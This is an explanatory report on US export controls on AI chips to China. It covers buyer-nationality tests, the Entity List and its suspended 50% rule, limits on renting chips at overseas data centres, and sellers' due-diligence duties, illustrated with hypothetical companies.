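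Chinese designers have no way left to overcome the presumption that a chip is a data-centre chip, because BIS doesn't accept them as approved designers. This could affect much more than AI chips. Xiaomi's 3-nanometre phone processor has about 19 billion transistors, so TSMC could previously ship it without a licence once the count had been confirmed. If ETNews's reading is right, TSMC must now presume that it is a data-centre chip and get a licence before sending it to Xiaomi.

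The rule also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, make or store them. This exception should allow TSMC to send dies for an approved designer such as Nvidia to a packaging plant in Malaysia, even though Malaysia is now on the licence list.

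BIS did not restore a worldwide licence requirement. If a front company based itself in a country outside the listed groups and hid its Chinese owner, a foundry might have to presume that the company's chip was controlled but would see no reason to apply for a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but would probably do so only after officials noticed that the trade had moved.

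### Why foreign companies mostly comply

International law generally lets a government regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. A Taiwanese foundry's sale to a Malaysian company fits neither category. The US government argues that its authority over American technology extends to products made with it. Critics reply that goods have no nationality, and that a company should not need permission from the seller's government to use a machine it has bought.

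American allies successfully resisted a similar claim in 1982. President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they were American-owned or used American technology under licence. The British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts. A Dutch court told an American-owned company to deliver its goods and found that international law did not support the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months.

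Foreign chip companies are in a weaker position than the European pipeline suppliers were, because they depend on continuing supplies from the United States. A foundry that defied BIS could lose spare parts, maintenance and software, and BIS could put it on the Entity List. TSMC's largest customers are also American. The pipeline suppliers mostly had the equipment they needed and the support of their governments. Taiwan's government has moved closer to US policy, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers.

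BIS also rewards governments that adopt similar controls. Some foreign lithography equipment for advanced chipmaking is subject to the EAR if it contains any controlled American content, but BIS makes an exception if the exporting country has its own controls on the equipment. Japan introduced such controls in 2023. In the November rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter limits on their chip purchases.

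Compliance still burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. ETNews reports concern about Samsung's foundry business and South Korea's packaging companies, six of which are on BIS's approved list. Small designers without approved status were the main users of certain routes, and BIS has now closed those routes to some of them. The South Korean companies may lose orders because of a foreign government's policy.

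Over time, these controls give foreign companies a reason to stop using American technology. Replacing some of it would help a manufacturer stay under the 25% limit on American content, but the foreign direct product rule would still apply as long as one essential American machine remained. For TSMC or Samsung, replacing every such machine would take many years and probably make their chips worse. Chinese factories have a much stronger incentive to try, since BIS already restricts what they can buy.

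Foundries that comply with American controls risk being sued in China. Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed Chinese companies to sue businesses that carry out foreign measures against them, and both Samsung and TSMC have factories in China. For now, the American threat is more serious. TSMC gave up Huawei, its second-largest customer, in 2020 and continued to grow, but it could not run its most advanced factories for long without American suppliers.

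## Who counts as a Chinese buyer

To follow the AI chip rules, a seller must know whether its customer is Chinese, but US export law has no single test for that. The answer may depend on where the chips are going, where the buyer is registered, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, or who owns its shares.

### One Singapore company, four tests

Suppose a company called Kallang Compute, registered in Singapore, wants AI servers for its own use at a data centre in Osaka. A group in Shenzhen owns 60% of Kallang, and Singaporean investors own the rest. A Chinese company on the Entity List owns 55% of the Shenzhen group.

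| Test | Kallang's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips go | Japan | No licence needed |
| Where the buyer is registered | Singapore | None on its own |
| Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | China | Licence needed for AI chips |
| Who owns the shares | A listed company, through the Shenzhen group | Licence needed for nearly all US goods, but only when the ownership rule is in force |

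If Kallang put the servers in Singapore instead, the delivery test would also require a licence, because Singapore is one of the five countries in the November 2026 rule. That test can also apply to non-Chinese companies. For example, an American bank needs a licence to install the same servers in Shanghai.

The headquarters test applies almost everywhere, but only to AI chips and products that contain them, so Kallang could still freely buy ordinary office servers. The ownership test covers a much broader range of items, but it applies only if the owners are on the Entity List, so it would not restrict a subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company.

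Kallang is restricted under the ownership rule, even though the listed company's indirect share of it is only 33% (55% of 60%). The listed company owns at least half of the Shenzhen group, so the group is restricted. The group owns at least half of Kallang, so Kallang is restricted too.

### The Entity List and companies it doesn't name

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. They add an organisation by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, as BIS explained when it listed a large group of Chinese chip companies in December 2024. Sellers like lists because a computer can check buyers against them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, asked BIS to publish more names instead of relying on warning signs.

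A list covers only the organisations named on it. A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so before September 2025 it could usually keep buying after BIS had listed its parent. For example, BIS listed Inspur Group, one of China's largest server makers, in March 2023, but didn't add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

Controls are even harder to apply to new companies. BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix within months of the listing, and that it had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers, using Nvidia's chips. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after its founding.

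An organisation on the list legally remains there if it changes its name, but a seller's screening software may not match the new name to the listing. This is roughly how Cadence's sales staff in China kept supplying a listed military university. An agent can register a company in days, whereas BIS needs evidence and a committee vote to list one, so the list will probably always lag behind new companies.

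### The 50 percent rule and its suspension

BIS tried to deal with subsidiaries through the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. As BIS (2025) summarised it, a company automatically comes under Entity List restrictions if listed organisations own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so a business is restricted if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

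BIS modelled the rule on one the Treasury uses for financial sanctions. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS went further by applying the strictest restrictions to a company whose listed owners face different ones.

The rule also required a seller to get a licence if it knew its customer had a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of the stake, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. This matters in China, where foreigners have had more trouble getting company records since about 2023. BIS eased the rule's introduction with a temporary licence, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier says allowed certain sales to companies in allied countries, and to joint ventures with allied companies, until 28 November 2025.

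A fixed percentage is simple to apply, but companies can easily plan around it. If a listed group sold part of a subsidiary and kept 49%, the subsidiary would escape the automatic restriction, though a careful exporter might still want to know who had bought the rest.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after Trump and Xi reached an agreement under which China suspended its newest restrictions on rare earths, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. Kharon noted that BIS would keep pursuing shell and front companies during the suspension, and that the rule was due to return in November 2026.

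On 5 November 2026, BIS filed an extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the trade truce, and China's response supports that reading. On 9 November, China's Commerce Ministry said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry said this implemented an agreement from the two countries' eighth round of trade talks.

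Both suspensions run out at about the same time in January. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but whether the rule is in force now seems to depend at least as much on trade talks as on that aim. Suspending the rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers most foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more for goods such as ordinary chip-design software, which an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can again buy for most purposes without a licence.

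### Did Chinese subsidiaries abroad need a licence?

Under the headquarters test, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia counts as a Chinese buyer. BIS has required licences for sales to such buyers since 17 November 2023. But from May 2025 to May 2026, sellers had reason to doubt that BIS was enforcing the requirement for the best chips.

The doubt began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which in January 2025 moved the part of the requirement covering upper-tier chips into a new worldwide licence requirement and left the part covering lower-tier chips where it was. When BIS gave up enforcing the rule four months later, it didn't say whether this included sales to Chinese companies abroad. For a year, it was therefore less clear how the controls applied to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia if it was buying upper-tier chips than if it was buying lower-tier ones.

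On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began to spread through the government. Hawkins, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, reports that people outside the administration wrote it. They argued that the United States now had no effective restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. They also claimed, without evidence, that BIS had told one company in writing that it needed no licence for such sales in most countries. A BIS official denied this but said the agency was checking its records for any similar written statements.

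BIS responded two days later, on Sunday, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It confirmed that AI chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its decision not to enforce that rule had never affected the requirement. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) said that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

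The guidance didn't settle what the law had been during the previous year. Some officials thought sales to Chinese subsidiaries in most countries had been legal until that Sunday, according to Hawkins. BIS held that there had never been a gap and that any company that sold without a licence had broken the law. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, wrote that BIS needed to issue the guidance because it had stopped enforcing some of its controls, Tom's Hardware reported. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggested that the sales had been illegal all along but the government had failed to stop them.

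Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* that the administration's failure to update the rules "may have inadvertently allowed America's most advanced AI chips" to reach Chinese companies. They called for clear and comprehensive guidance, and for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing a loophole, although BIS said the loophole had never existed. Warren's July letter to Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, also asked for anything BIS had written to companies on this question since May 2025.

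BIS has the better argument on the text. The requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, and an agency doesn't repeal a rule by announcing that it won't enforce it. But a server maker that looked up the requirement for upper-tier chips would have found it only among the provisions BIS had said it would not enforce. If that company had sold servers to a Chinese subsidiary, it could reasonably argue it had no fair warning. BIS may have recognized this problem. Its guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had, but didn't define the phrase.

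Nobody has established how many chips reached Chinese subsidiaries this way. Tom's Hardware repeated a claim of hundreds of thousands, whereas Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had happened. Nvidia and AMD could not have used the gap, because BIS had separately restricted their direct sales to Chinese customers anywhere. Only companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers could have used it, but most AI chips are sold in servers. Nvidia said its partners had always acted as if the loophole did not exist, and some companies did apply for licences to send its chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

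The November 2026 rule removed the cause of the confusion, because BIS kept the headquarters test without the worldwide requirement.

### Hard cases for the headquarters test

When BIS introduced the test in 2023, it didn't define "headquartered" and asked companies how to define it. The May 2026 guidance doesn't define it either. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use the country under whose laws a company is organised, because a seller can look that up. The alternative was to weigh several kinds of connection to a country, which would be more realistic but harder to apply.

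Under the association's proposal, subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in Malaysia or Japan would not have counted as Chinese, because all three parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. This was a serious flaw, since the proposal would have excluded much of what BIS was trying to control.

Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If a company's managers actually move and it has no Chinese parent, the headquarters test probably no longer covers it, even if its founders are Chinese citizens and many of its engineers stay in China. Renting an office and changing the address on the website shouldn't be enough, but a seller may not be able to tell whether the managers have moved. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS whether sellers would have to keep checking, since a head office can move without notice.

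Since November 2026, a Chinese company that moves its head office to Singapore has gained less access to chips, because chips going there need a licence anyway. Moving to Tokyo would help more. A Japanese company that moved its head office to Shanghai could probably keep the chips it already had in Osaka, because no sale would take place and the chips' user and use would stay the same.

If a Chinese company owns 70% of a joint venture in Japan and a Japanese company owns 30%, the ultimate parent is fairly clearly Chinese, and if the shares are reversed, it is fairly clearly Japanese. A 50–50 venture managed from Tokyo is much harder to classify. The answer may depend on who appoints the directors or has the deciding vote, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to give specific criteria if it meant to use control as the test. The Affiliates Rule would give a definite answer,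 since 50% ownership is enough, but only if the rule were in force and the Chinese partner were on the Entity List.

A minority Chinese investor, such as a company with 30% of a Japanese data-centre business, normally isn't the business's parent, so the headquarters test doesn't apply. But the investor might have more influence than its shares suggest if it is also the business's main lender and largest customer. In the November rule, BIS told data centres, foundries and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. A seller must therefore find out about the 30% stake, but the stake alone doesn't mean the sale needs a licence. If the investor rents the computing power, the controls on remote access may apply instead.

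A Singaporean director might register a front company that lists no Chinese shareholders and buys chips for a company in Beijing. The licence requirement still applies, because it covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, whoever signs the order. According to Warren's letter, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls.

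It can be hard to find out whether a Chinese company is behind a purchase. The seller sees a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, and only the buyer's bank records or private agreements may show who is paying. US officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, over its links to China. Under the November rule, a front company in Singapore has to apply for a licence because of its location, so BIS at least gets a chance to ask who is behind it. But the exemption for buyers with an American parent gives anyone setting up a front company a reason to make an American company its parent.

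## Renting controlled chips from data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent a thousand H100s in Malaysia without a US licence, although it needed one to buy even a single H100 anywhere in the world. US rules require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Renting involved none of these, because the Malaysian operator bought the chips for its own business and kept them in its own racks. The Chinese company sent data and received results over the internet.

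BIS had approved this reading in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took a similar view of software. Foreigners could use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Rentals are arguably preferable to sales because the chips stay outside China and the operator can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas nobody can recall a server from Shenzhen. But the customer may already have trained a model and copied its weights, which fit on a few hard drives and keep working after the operator closes the account.

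### How much Chinese companies rented

BIS did not estimate the total when it announced the new rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from press reports of single deals, some of which were large.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November it reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called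 Aolani Cloud.

The business disrupted by the new rule gives another rough measure of Chinese rentals abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of it were three-year rentals at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, it would cover about 160,000 chips. Some of this business may not have involved Chinese customers, because the rule also restricts ordinary sales to five countries. Even so, Chinese companies were probably renting at least tens of thousands of chips abroad.

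### The data-centre control, term by term

The November 2026 rule formally leaves the 2009 position in place and controls the chips that go into the data centre rather than the rental. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an AI chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS includes indirect access, so a seller still needs a licence if they know that a middleman will rent the servers and sublet them to a Chinese developer.

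Whether a sale breaks the rules depends on what the seller knows at the time. A server maker does not break them by selling to an operator that has no Chinese customers and shows no sign that it will take any on, even if the operator later signs one.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator that ran one hall in Johor and another across the strait in Batam this way would have to add their TPP together. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

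It's less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to different Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would add it together. Two unrelated Chinese start-ups with 500 H100s each, for example, would exceed the limit only if their chips were counted together.

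A later change of use can also require a licence. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 600 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, to a developer in Hangzhou. A year later the developer asks for 200 more, which would bring the total to about 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence before it agrees, because the new use is an in-country transfer even though no chip moves. This holds even if the operator bought its servers second-hand and never dealt with an American company.

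The usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply if the operator knows the system will serve Chinese customers above the limit. The control covers all processors in 3A090, including the lower tier, and the computers that contain them. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or chips too slow for 3A090.

ByteDance probably gains most from the exemption for commercial recommender systems, since TikTok relies on one. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, and the same servers could rank videos by day and train a language model at night. A data-centre operator can see how much power a customer uses but usually can't see what the customer is computing.

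BIS will review applications case by case, but would presume refusal if the same Chinese company applied to buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. So the new rule still favours renting over buying, which makes sense if officials want to be able to cut a customer off.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a shorter grace period, until 21 December 2026. BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies concentrate on the limit and on how to add up linked sites.

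### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

Under this part of the rule, an operator can rent out up to 757 H100-class chips (11,984,824 TPP) without a licence. A 758th would take the total over the limit. The number is much smaller for Blackwell chips. The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds.

| System | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | In complete machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight-chip server | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers |
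| B200, eight-chip server | 36,000 | 333 | 41 servers |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks |

The GB300 has such a high TPP because Nvidia raised the chip's speed on 4-bit numbers more than on longer ones, and BIS counts the highest result. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit, and ByteDance's 36,000 chips total more than 100 times the limit.

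A company using 757 H100s, just under the limit, could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that V3, from December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, which would take the same company more than four and a half years. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took roughly 13 times as much computing as that Llama model. If each chip worked at the same rate as in the Llama training, the company would need about 60 years.

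The limit is therefore low enough to rule out training a frontier model from scratch at one site, but it still allows developers to train smaller models, run experiments and adapt models that others have trained. DeepSeek-V3 shows that efficient developers can do a good deal with less computing power. If training methods continue to improve, a fixed limit will allow better models each year, even if the number of chips stays the same or falls.

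Running a finished model is much easier than training one. At two H100s per copy, 757 chips could run 378 copies of a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, and each copy can answer many users at once. BIS says it wants to deny computing power at a level useful for "training or running" advanced models, but the limit restricts training much more than running.

### Splitting the work among providers

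A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,500 in total, and stay under the limit at every one. No operator would need a licence under the data-centre control.

This helps least when training one large model, because links between distant sites are far slower than those inside a building. Researchers have trained models across distant sites by exchanging updates less often, but usually less efficiently and at smaller scale. BIS could also argue that sites working on one training run are "linked", whoever connected them. That argument may not help much in practice, because each operator sees only its own part and may not know the others exist.

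Some work is easier to split across data centres. A company can answer customers' questions from ten sites almost as well as from one, and the trial answers that models write in reinforcement learning can also come from many sites. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run their models abroad, which would fit both the limit and the technical difficulty of splitting training across sites.

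BIS could close this gap by counting all the computing power that a Chinese company rents worldwide. But no operator could calculate that total, so BIS would have to collect reports from every operator and add them up. The per-site limit is weaker, but an operator can apply it using its own records.

### Who is behind the account?

Data centres that serve Chinese companies have to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

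Operators say they often know a customer only by a company name and a bank account. A Singaporean reseller may rent a whole data hall and divide it among clients that the operator never meets. A Chinese developer can log in through a server in Tokyo, so the internet address that the operator sees is weak evidence of where the developer is.

This objection is strongest for small customers, which the rule mostly does not affect. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $17 million a year. An operator signing a contract that large can ask who owns the customer, who pays and what the chips will be used for, and can ban unnamed users in the contract. A front company could still lie, and the operator would then probably lack the knowledge that would make it liable, unless it had ignored obvious signs. The Chinese company would keep its access until somebody found out.

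### Services that began before the rule

BIS says operators that miss the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean trouble buying more chips. This is a mild threat, perhaps because BIS's legal power is limited. An operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips exports nothing and does not change how they are used, so there may be no event for which BIS can require a licence. An operator with no plans to expand could decide to risk the restrictions, though it will need spare parts and eventually replacement chips.

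The rule also makes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable". The operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, on which they had good reason to rely. BIS's best answer is a policy statement it issued in May 2025, on the day it gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In it, BIS warned cloud providers that a licence might be necessary if they knew that chips would train models for Chinese parties for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

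That statement supports BIS in cases with a known military purpose, but it doesn't show that ordinary commercial rentals were illegal. In the new rule, BIS describes the control as new and as a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that the existing controls didn't already cover those rentals.

### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers chips sent to these countries or transferred within one of them, even if no Chinese company is involved. This puts the five in much the same position as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, which were already on the licence list.

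The exclusion for American-owned companies lets Microsoft equip a data centre in Johor without a licence if the seller reports the transaction, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Alibaba, because the exclusion doesn't exempt it from the data-centre control.

BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this, and doesn't show that more licensing would work better than enforcing the old rules. Public reports, including those about Megaspeed, make it easy to explain why Malaysia and Singapore are on the list, but Brazil is harder to explain. TikTok's plan for a very large data centre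 in the north-eastern state of Ceará may have been a factor, but BIS hasn't said so. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but without some explanation, a government on the list can't know what it would have to change to get off it.

BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter limits on chips and a lower standing in the export control system. It could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. But renting computers to a Chinese company is normally legal in Malaysia, so the Malaysian government would have to enforce an American rule against its own companies or risk punishment.

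Two of the five governments had already acted on their own. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, and Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations. Both steps concern chips that physically leave the country. Neither government had agreed to the much larger request to stop its data centres from serving Chinese customers.

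China's government called the rule long-arm jurisdiction and threatened countermeasures. It also had reason to complain about the timing, because BIS announced the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been using such loopholes "for years".

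### Sellers go further than the rule

Nvidia began restricting rentals before BIS did. In early November 2026 its sales teams told data-centre customers to limit Chinese companies to 49% of their business, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia doesn't seem to have put the policy in an official document. A share of business is a poor measure of risk, since 49% of a large operator's capacity could be tens of thousands of chips. Foreign cloud providers still objected, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the complaint that "it will definitely hurt business".

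Sellers became much stricter after the rule, telling smaller cloud companies that they could not buy Nvidia chips if they leased any computing power to Chinese businesses, according to a CNBC report summarised in The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Some chips meant for data centres with Chinese clients now need other buyers. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia also told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that banks have paused related loans.

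BIS allows a data centre to rent 757 H100s to Chinese customers, so a seller that bans all such rentals goes far beyond what BIS requires. The ban is still sensible for the seller, because it can't easily monitor a customer's rentals after delivery, and the profit from one more small cloud company is trivial compared with the risk of an export case. Operators in the host countries bear most of the cost, and some of them borrowed to build halls they may now be unable to fill.

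American cloud companies also lose some business. Oracle, for example, counts ByteDance among its large customers. But American companies can still get chips into the five countries without a licence while their local rivals wait, and some of those rivals' other customers will presumably switch to American providers. Defenders of the rule can answer that American companies are easier for BIS to inspect and punish, which is true. But a rule about Chinese access also gives those companies an advantage over Malaysian ones that have no Chinese customers.

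Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese companies could expose both the customers and Nvidia to legal action. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) links the warning to the rule, while The Korea Daily links it to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress. Nvidia may well have had both in mind.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill introduced in 2025 by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would amend the 2018 Act so that the government could control foreigners' use of American items over a network, as well as the movement of those items. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports don't apply to remote access, which gives China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

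The power to require a licence for the rental itself would fix two weaknesses in the November rule. First, BIS could require a licence whether or not the chip had recently moved or changed its use, and operators with old contracts could not carry on without one. Second, the power would cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule doesn't seem to cover those, because a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, even if a company in Beijing rents it the next day.

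Critics object that the power is very broad. Almost every online service runs on items subject to US jurisdiction, and cloud companies fear having to check ordinary foreign customers who rent a few servers. Supporters reply that BIS would still have to write rules on which access needs a licence, and that it could set a limit like the current one. The bill was still pending in the Senate in late November 2026. If it lapses when this Congress ends, BIS will have to keep regulating rentals through its controls on the chips.

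## What sellers must check and how violations are punished

Some licence requirements, including the one for data centres that serve Chinese companies, apply only if the seller knows something about the buyer or the use. The EAR define knowledge broadly, to include both certainty about a fact and awareness of "a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts. This standard has been in the EAR since 1996, and American law on bribing foreign officials uses the same one, according to the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement.

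BIS doesn't define "high probability" as a percentage. In 2004 it proposed lowering the standard to what a reasonable person would think more likely than not, but it never adopted the change. A seller that was careless and noticed nothing can therefore still argue that it didn't know, though that argument is much weaker if someone at the company has written an email about the odd customer.

Whose knowledge counts is also unsettled. Export Law Blog complains that the EAR leave open when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. Cadence's sales staff in China had hidden a customer's identity from compliance staff, and BIS's settlement with Cadence relied on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) calls this an escalation. After that case, a company can't safely assume that ignorance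 at head office will protect it.

BIS can fine a company for many violations even if the company didn't know it was breaking the rules. For example, it can fine a company that ships an AI server to Shanghai without a licence because it misread the chip's export classification code. Some licence requirements do depend on what the seller knows, and knowledge also makes a charge more serious. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

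### Red flags

A red flag is a sign that a buyer may not be who it says it is, or may not use the goods as it claims. Under BIS's general guidance, a seller that sees no red flags can mostly take its customer's word. A seller that sees one must ask about it and get a satisfactory explanation before shipping. If doubts remain, it must either drop the sale or give BIS the facts and apply for a licence. It may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff not to ask.

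BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for AI chips. Some concern the buyer's history, such as having bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022. Others concern its premises: a home address, a virtual office, or an address close to that of a listed company. Other red flags include a buyer that won't name its parent company, a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling, and a cloud provider that can't confirm its users are not headquartered in China.

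A red flag only obliges the seller to ask questions, and several of these signs are weak on their own. For example, many honest AI cloud companies bought no advanced chips before October 2022 because they were founded after that date.

BIS also recommends seven checks on new customers. They include looking up the customer's date of incorporation and owners, getting a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what, and getting written confirmation from the data centre. BIS suggests visiting the site or sending an independent auditor, and taking extra care with data centres of 10 megawatts or more. The checks are voluntary, but a seller that skipped them and turned out to be supplying a Chinese front company would have trouble showing that it had not avoided learning the facts.

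### An order from Manila

In a hypothetical case, Pasig Cloud, a company registered in Manila in March 2026, asks a California server maker for 64 servers with eight B200 chips each. At an assumed $400,000 per server, the order comes to $25.6 million. The Philippines is not on the licence list, so the sale needs a licence only if a Chinese company is behind the buyer or the use.

The buyer, Pasig, is new and has never bought advanced chips, so the seller asks for its business licence, the names of its owners and the installation address. Pasig names two Filipino shareholders and a data centre outside Manila, and says its customers are local banks. The seller can carry on, but it should check the answers.

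The seller writes to the data centre, which replies that Pasig has rented only 200 kilowatts. The 64 servers would draw about 900 kilowatts, so the seller must stop until Pasig explains the difference. Pasig says that most of the servers will go to another site but won't give the address. Meanwhile a Mandarin-speaking colleague finds that the Chinese version of Pasig's website offers AI training to customers in Shenzhen, which the English version doesn't mention.

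At this point a careful seller doesn't ship. It has an unknown address, a false account of the installation and an advertisement aimed at Chinese customers, though no proof of a Chinese user. The order comes to 18.4 million TPP, so Pasig could easily exceed the limit of 12 million for Chinese customers at one data centre. The seller can apply for a licence and tell BIS all of this, or refuse the order.

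A signed promise from Pasig not to serve Chinese companies would not solve the problem, because the seller has facts that contradict it. Cutting the first delivery to 14 servers, which would fit within 200 kilowatts, would not solve it either, and an email proposing that would be good evidence of deliberate avoidance. If the seller discovered the truth only after delivery, it could not repair or upgrade the servers without BIS's permission, because the EAR forbid anyone to continue a transaction they know involves a violation.

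### From a tip to a penalty

If the server maker shipped anyway, BIS might hear of it from a competitor, a bank or a former employee, or notice the sale in the export declaration, which names the buyer and the value. BIS analysts compare shipping records with licences and intelligence reports, and choose some buyers for an end-use check. An officer can visit the buyer before BIS decides on a licence (a pre-licence check) or look for the goods at the site after delivery (a post-shipment verification).

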